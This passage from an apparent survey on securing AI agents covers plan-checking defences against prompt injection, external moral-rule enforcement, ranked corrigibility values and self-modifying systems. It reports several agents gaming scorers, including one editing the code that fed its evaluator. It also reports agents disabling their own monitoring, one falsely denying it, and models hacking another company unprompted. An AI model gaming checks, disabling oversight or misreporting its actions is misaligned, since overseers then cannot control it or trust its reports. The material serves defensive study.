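*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) returns to writing the whole plan at once, and checks every flow before anything runs. The planner gets one call per request. Its plan can contain only six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, querying the quarantined model, showing something to the user, branching on a condition, and repeating steps for each item in a list. Tool inputs can't include calculations, so the checker can trace where every value comes from without running the plan.

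If any tool call would break the policy, SPA rejects the whole plan. The planner cannot try again, because a planner that was told why each plan failed could keep revising until one got past the checker. If the plan passes, the interpreter runs it exactly as written.

SPA's checker also tracks how data affects which steps a plan takes. Suppose a plan emails Harrow only if the company's bank balance is low. Harrow could learn something about the balance from receiving the email, whatever it contains. SPA gives the email step the balance's confidentiality label and blocks it. FIDES tracks only direct flows and would miss this leak. Costa and colleagues accept this limitation because preventing such leaks would rule out too many useful tasks.

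SPA's main purpose is to protect agents that remember things between requests. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA shows Tuesday's planner a description of the saved result, but not its contents. The plan can retrieve the account number, but the number keeps its untrusted label, so the checker can still block the payment.

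Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo and on a version of AgentDojo that spreads each task over several requests. The attacker knew which tools the agent would need to carry out the attacker's goal. The table gives percentages, and task success was measured without attacks.

| Benchmark | Flow checks | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0 | 0.4 |
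| AgentDojo | On | 29.0 | 0.0 |
| Several requests per task | Off | 62.5 | 0.3 |
| Several requests per task | On | 35.3 | 0.2 |

SPA had already rejected the plan in at least two of the successes counted in the 0.2 per cent, so this figure probably overstates what the checks let through.

On AgentDojo, the attacker succeeded in four of 949 attempts against the fixed plan alone. Adding the flow checks prevented those four but reduced task success by 24 percentage points. The benefit looks small next to that loss because the attack relies mainly on planted instructions, which a fixed plan already blocks. The checks are meant to catch forged values, such as a wrong account number, so these results are a poor measure of how much fraud the checks would prevent.

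Usefulness fell because the checker rejected about 53 per cent of plans, usually for passing untrusted data to a tool that required trusted inputs. A better planner might avoid some of these rejections, but not when the task itself needs an untrusted value. Girrens and Wang suggest setting separate requirements for each input, as in the policy that accepts an untrusted amount but not an untrusted account number.

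They also tried hiding the descriptions of installed tools from the planner, since an attacker might have written one of those descriptions too. The planner then had to invent the tools it needed, and SPA tried to match them to real ones. Task success on AgentDojo fell to 14.1 per cent even without flow checks, mostly because the matching failed.

### Planning without seeing the screen

Foerster and colleagues had a planner write a complete program for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. The planner never saw the screen, even though such an agent normally looks at it before every click. The program has branches for the situations the agent might encounter. As it runs, a quarantined model describes the screen, and another call compares the description with a prediction, such as "a cookie banner is visible". The interpreter uses the yes or no answer to select a branch, and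 the quarantined model supplies the coordinates for clicks.

These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for the AgentDojo plans, and roughly half of their steps were fallbacks that didn't run. A bookkeeper could check the three-line plan for paying Harrow at a glance, but would struggle to review more than 200 lines of code with 40 branches.

On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design kept up to 57 per cent of frontier models' performance. This figure comes from tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system completed 62 of 109 tasks. A task counted as completed if any of five separately written plans worked. With one plan per task, the system completed 28.4 per cent. The lower figure matters more for an agent that pays invoices, because a company can't make a payment five times and keep the best result.

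The quality of the planner mattered most. On one set of 60 tasks, three very different screen-operating models all succeeded on 65 to 68 per cent when given five attempts. Foerster and colleagues therefore expect better reasoning models to make the method more useful without any change to the design. An agent that planned once used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while a version based on FIDES that planned at every step used 29.6 times as many.

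False observations can still influence which of the prepared branches runs.

### Asking a person less often

Comparisons of task success can make these designs look worse than they are. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that researchers usually compare a protected agent that works alone with an unprotected one that nobody would leave unsupervised. In practice, products such as GitHub Copilot ask for approval before many of their actions. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measured how many tasks an agent could complete without asking for approval, when approval was required for every important action it couldn't show to be safe.

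By this measure, labels make an agent more useful. With the model o3-mini on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent needed approval for every important action, so it completed only 24.3 per cent of tasks without help. The same agent with labels completed 35.5 per cent, and FIDES completed 50.1 per cent.

Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner has access to the policies and the labels. FIDES's planner doesn't, so it sometimes reads an untrusted variable unnecessarily and its next action is blocked. Prudentia's planner has to justify reading a variable and list what it will do afterwards. Prudentia completed 59.1 per cent of tasks without help. With another model, o4-mini, it needed an average total of 19.2 interventions across all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2 per cent against 75.7.

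Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. Users may also consider each request more carefully when there are fewer, since people who see too many tend to approve them without thinking. But an endorsement covers everything in the email, so if the bookkeeper endorses a list of ten payments without noticing that one is forged, the agent can make all ten. Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their tests that people would make the right decision, so the results don't show how often users would make this mistake.

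### Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of actions would complete it whatever the data contained. Forwarding the three latest emails is data-independent, but "Do what the accountant's email asks" is not, because nobody can plan the steps before reading the email. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks likewise tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks them by design.

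Branches help when the planner can foresee the possibilities. A plan can include one branch for a matching account number and another for a mismatch, but not one for every request that an accountant might make. More capable planners will foresee more, but they can't remove the conflict, because these tasks require outside text to determine the agent's actions, and control-flow integrity forbids that.

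Someone therefore has to decide which outside text the agent may follow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a verified signature, such as one from a known software maintainer, could justify trusting a document more. It also warns that labels tend to spread as an agent combines its data, until all the data carries every restriction and the labels are useless. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that systems with denser connections between agents tend to lose less usefulness.

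### What the guarantees assume

Unlike training, SPA and similar designs give guarantees that hold for any text an attacker writes, including attacks nobody has thought of. But these guarantees depend on the user, the planner and the configuration all being trustworthy.

Dongol (2026) details the conditions in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. The interpreter must run the plan without letting the model skip or alter steps, every tool call must go through the checker, and outsiders must have no way to write to a trusted source. The last condition is easy to break. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers is not a trusted source, and neither is the company's supplier database if the invoice agent updates it from emails. A forged account number that got into the database last week would have a trusted label today, and the checker would allow the payment.

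These designs also can't correct a planner's mistakes. If the bookkeeper asks to pay Harrow's latest invoice and the planner mistakenly writes a plan to pay the oldest, the interpreter will carry out that plan. For this reason, Kolluri and colleagues note that flow checks can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks.

The guarantees don't cover a planner with bad aims either, and Girrens and Wang explicitly exclude such alignment failures. SPA treats any value the planner writes directly into a plan as being as trustworthy as the user's request, because the planner has seen no hostile text. A planner trying to steal money could therefore write an account number of its choosing into the plan, and the checker would accept it. Dongol's integrity test has the same gap. An agent passes if it pays both Bob and Mallory no matter what the invoice contains, because no outsider caused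 the extra payment.

*APPA* (2026) more cautiously assumes that the model may propose any tool call for any reason. The model can influence what the agent tries to do, but it can't authorize an action. This limits the damage a planner with bad aims could do, but the planner could still misuse any action the policy allows.

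## Keeping rules and controllers beyond the agent's reach

A fixed plan stops text in an invoice from changing an agent's steps, but it doesn't stop a planner from misusing the actions available to it. For rules to hold even then, the agent's own reasoning must be unable to change them. This is the most demanding test of protection because the threat now includes the agent as well as the data it reads.

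### Moral rules outside the task agent

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, object to agents in which one trained policy covers both getting the task done and staying within moral limits. In such an agent, people have no separate set of limits to inspect or dispute. Their design, GRACE, surrounds an existing agent with components that hold and enforce the rules. Each decision has three steps:

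1. The moral module turns observations into symbols, such as "the patient has expressed a wish", and applies rules that link reasons to types of action. When rules conflict, it consults a ranking. The result is a list of permitted types of action.
2. The decision module, which contains the original agent, picks the specific action that best serves the task and fits the list.
3. The guard checks that this action really belongs to a permitted type. If it doesn't, the guard blocks it and can make the decision module choose again.

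A moral advisor, such as a human overseer or a committee, can correct the system afterwards by naming the action that was wrong, the type of action it should have taken, and the reason.

Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an AI therapy assistant. It starts with a rule to follow the patient's explicit wishes and a lower-ranked rule to protect sensitive data. A patient then mentions a plan to go to a particular place and self-harm. The moral module classifies the location as sensitive and permits only protecting it, so the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk. The module then adds a rule to report such risks and ranks it above the privacy rule.

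In the next case, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The rule to report the risk now conflicts with the rule to follow the patient's wishes, and nobody has ranked the two, so the moral module permits either action and the decision module chooses. Jahn and colleagues see a benefit in this, because a neural network can weigh details that the rules omit. But it also means that a gap in the ranking leaves a serious moral question to the component the rules were meant to constrain. People can see the gap, though, and the advisor can close it by ranking one rule above the other.

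So far, the evidence for GRACE consists of worked cases like these and two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. Jahn and colleagues are still building the full version. They plan to measure how much usefulness an agent loses under GRACE, how reliably it keeps to the rules, and how well it takes advice from real overseers.

GRACE depends on translating observations and actions into symbols correctly. The moral module has to recognise a foreseeable risk in a patient's message, and the guard has to recognise that a particular phone call counts as reporting it. If the module misses a veiled hint, the rule about reporting never applies, however well its designers have protected it. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that matching actions to types is difficult when their effects are uncertain, and that the guard's check may be only probabilistic.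 Neural networks may also have to interpret the observations, and applying a formal rule would then depend on a classifier's fallible output.

Rules are easiest to enforce from outside when they mention only things that the guard can observe directly, because such rules need little translation. The invoice agent's £5,000 limit needs almost none, since the amount is a number in the payment request, but a rule against paying "suspicious" invoices would need a great deal.

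Protection also depends on who the advisor is. Jahn and colleagues would in principle let the task agent dispute a rule, but the advisor has the final say. They allow the advisor to be an expert committee or an ordinary user. If the therapy patient were the advisor, they could remove the rule about reporting harm.

### Ranking deference above the task

Rules can also be part of the agent's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes an agent that values deference to humans, and several other kinds of safety, above success at its task. A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown.

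An agent that adds up everything it values can give up deference in exchange for enough of something else. Suppose the invoice agent gets 10 points for waiting for the bookkeeper's approval and 1 point for every £100 it saves the company by paying at once. Paying a routine bill at once saves £300, which is worth only 3 points, so the agent waits. Then Harrow Paper threatens to stop deliveries, and paying at once would save £1,500. That is worth 15 points, so the agent pays without approval. If waiting earned 20 points, the agent would still pay without approval whenever doing so saved more than £2,000.

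Nayebi ranks five values in this order:

1. **Deference:** wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. **Switch access:** keep the off switch working.
3. **Truthfulness:** send only true messages.
4. **Caution:** avoid actions that greatly change what would be achievable later.
5. **Task reward:** do the job well.

Nayebi's agent still adds the five together. The ranking comes from a cap on the task reward and large gaps between the weights. The example below uses invented weights and keeps the task reward between -1 and 1.

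| Value | Weight | Possible scores | Most it can change the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 14 | −1 or 1 | 28 |
| Switch access | 7 | −1 to 0 | 7 |
| Truthfulness | 6 | −1 or 1 | 12 |
| Caution | 5 | −1 to 0 | 5 |
| Task reward | 1 | −1 to 1 | 2 |

Acting without approval loses 28 points and can gain at most 26 from everything else, so the agent always waits. Harrow's threat can't change this, because the task is worth at most 2 points however urgent it becomes. The agent waits because of the gaps and the cap, not because the five values have separate names. Removing the cap would bring the original problem back. The designer also has to calibrate the scores, because with these weights caution outweighs the task only if an action's penalty is more than 0.4. A harmful action with a smaller penalty could still be worthwhile to the agent.

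Nayebi proves that the ranking works exactly in a game with one round, in which the agent can act, wait for approval or switch itself off. The best policy is to wait, leave the switch alone, tell the truth, avoid irreversible steps, and only then pursue the task. This holds even if the person is poorly informed or sometimes wrong, because the agent earns its points for waiting whatever the answer is. Deference alone doesn't make the agent beneficial, because a perfectly deferential agent will still pay forged invoices if the bookkeeper approves everything without looking. To show that people gain from the agent, Nayebi therefore also assumes that the overseer refuses whenever acting looks worse than stopping.

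The result for longer tasks is weaker. Nayebi allows for small errors in what the agent has learned and in its planning, and derives an upper limit on the probability that it ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. But the margins between the weights must exceed anything the agent could gain in later steps. Under Nayebi's definitions, this is possible only if the agent values a reward one step ahead less than an eleventh as much as an immediate one. If it values that reward a twelfth as much, the limit on the probability of failure grows about twelvefold with each extra step. The theorem therefore covers very short-sighted agents over a few steps, but not an invoice agent that schedules a month of payments.

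The proofs also assume that nobody has altered the values. Nayebi would hard-wire them and have every sub-agent inherit an exact copy. If an attacker overwrites them, the guarantees no longer apply, and no general procedure can determine whether any given altered agent will ever misbehave. For any computer program, someone could build an agent that misbehaves if and only if that program eventually stops. A procedure that always predicted misbehaviour would therefore also predict whether any program stops, which is known to be impossible. Checking for misbehaviour within a limited number of steps is feasible.

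Ranking the values removes the agent's reasons for resisting its overseers, but the designers still need another way to keep the ranking itself in place.

### EURISKO's protected code

Rules and controllers are hardest to protect in a program whose purpose includes changing itself. Soar turned its own deliberation into new rules, but it used a fixed procedure to do so. In Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, by contrast, each rule had a number for its worth, and the rules could modify one another and the rest of the program.

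Lenat reported in 1983 that one of the first rules EURISKO created soon had almost the highest possible worth. The rule was useless, but it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery. Another new rule, meant to delete all the rules that EURISKO had written, happened to delete itself among the first.

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the rules could also edit any safeguard in the code. His remedy was a small meta level of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify. EURISKO's strategy remained editable, and only the code that needed protection from the rules became fixed. Lenat separated this code to protect it, whereas Clancey had separated NEOMYCIN's strategy to make it readable.

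### The Gödel machine and its proofs

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* proposed a stricter condition for self-modification. A Gödel machine starts with a formal description of its hardware, its own code and its utility function, which defines its goal. Part of the code searches for proofs, and the machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that making the change now is more useful than continuing to look for a better one.

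The agent can rewrite any part of its code. According to *2006* (2007), a short history of AI, a rewrite may even destroy the proof searcher. The design requires a proof for each rewrite instead of protecting part of the code.

That requirement protects only what the utility function includes. If the invoice agent's utility function counted prompt payments but not approvals, the agent might find a valid proof that it should delete the approval check. The company would have to write all its limits on the agent into the utility function before the machine started, and the formal description of the world would have to be correct.

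### Testing in place of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, regard such proofs as impossible in practice for most changes. A new testing tool ought to help a coding agent, for example, but it may confuse the language model that has to use it. Their system tries each change out:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, which at first contains a single coding agent. A high score makes an agent more likely to be picked, and having many offspring makes it less likely.
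2. The agent examines records of its own test runs, proposes an improvement, and edits its own code to add it.
3. The system tests the new version on coding problems. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The language model never changes, so the agent is in effect rewriting its own harness. After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of faults in real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The best agents had more precise editing tools, and they made several attempts at a problem and chose the best. Progress soon slowed in a comparison where the original agent did all the editing, so the improved agents were also better at making improvements.

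The experiments ran in isolated environments with time limits. The archive recorded every change and which version it came from, and the procedure for choosing parents was fixed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report no harmful behaviour, but in a separate experiment they found an agent cheating.

The researchers in that experiment wanted agents to stop inventing the results of tools they hadn't used. They hid the scoring code because agents cheated more often when they could see it. One agent still got a perfect score without solving the problem. It changed the part of its own program that produced the scorer's evidence, despite an instruction to leave that part alone.

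The scorer was intact, but its input came from code the agent could edit. This is worse than the forged email that misleads the invoice agent's stopping rule, because here the agent itself corrupted the report. To protect a monitor, designers also have to protect whatever supplies its information. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest, which is close to Lenat's remedy.

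### A meta agent that edits itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed prompt written for coding to direct an agent's search for improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this part of the system editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

The experiments tested hyperagents on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The table gives median scores over five runs, where higher is better.

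| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Meta agent kept fixed | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement was learning how to submit an answer. Hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted system could be due to chance, but their lead over the version with a fixed meta agent is statistically significant, which is good evidence that editing the meta agent helped. On the Polyglot coding problems, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, roughly as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

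Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also moved agents from the first two tasks to a new one, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They gave the system 50 rounds to produce better task agents. It improved the score by 0.630 when they transferred the whole hyperagent, by 0.620 with only the meta agent, and by 0.100 with only the task agent. It made no progress when they transferred neither. The useful additions to the meta agent included a record of how each version had performed and a memory for lessons from earlier attempts.

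The meta agent shared an editable program with the task agent but remained a distinct component that people could remove and reuse. People can also read its code. But that code is not protected from the agent, and people who understand one version may find that the next works differently.

Even here, a hyperagent can't change the evaluator, the task data, the language model or the number of rounds, and in the main experiments it couldn't change how the system picks parents. It runs in an isolated container with no general access to outside networks, and the system logs every prompt, tool call and code change. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites research that treats isolation and hidden evaluators as part of "environment engineering".

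These safeguards have limits. Hiding the final test problems keeps their answers from leaking, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that an agent could still game the scores used during the search. They also warn that self-improving systems may change faster than people can audit them.

Developers also face pressure to shrink the protected part. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues keep the evaluator fixed partly for safety, but describe this as a limit on self-improvement and suggest making it editable in future. In preliminary experiments, they have already let the system change how it picks parents. If each extension raises scores, developers will have a reason to keep going, but they need the evaluator to check whether the scores are still meaningful.

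### Monitors that agents could switch off

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the systems that monitored them for misbehaviour (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent was repairing software and turned off automatic alerts to the security team, because it had earlier been told not to send messages in a different step. The other was moving a program and removed its monitor to match a reference version, then told the user it hadn't removed the monitor.

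Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, and took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

OpenAI says the behaviour may be "benign" over-persistence, but that it has no satisfying explanation yet. The company is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring, and is making the monitoring harder to disable.

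The monitors were distinct from the agents' tasks, and the agents evidently recognised them as safeguards, so a clearer division between task knowledge and safety knowledge would probably not have helped. The weak point was that the agents' ordinary work gave them write access to the monitoring. If an agent lacks permission to change a monitor, an attempt to do so fails and can trigger an alert, so it does much less harm whether the agent has misread an instruction or is deliberately evading oversight. OpenAI can therefore restrict access before it knows which explanation is right.

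The false denial is another reason to keep records that the agent can't edit. A user who relied on the agent's account would have believed the monitor was still there.

Coding agents are hard to restrict in this way because their job is to change software, and the monitor may be part of that software. Developers could move the monitor into the service that runs the agent's programs and configure that service to run only monitored programs. The agent could then edit every file in its project without affecting the monitor.

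Permissions also work only if the agent can't break through them. ABC News reports that earlier in 2026 OpenAI's models hacked into another company, Hugging Face, without anyone directing them to. A read-only file is only as secure against such an agent as the computer that stores it.

The invoice agent's £5,000 limit is therefore better set at the bank than in any file on the company's computers. The agent could still raise the limit, however, if the company had given it the bookkeeper's login to download statements and that login also allowed changes to the limit.
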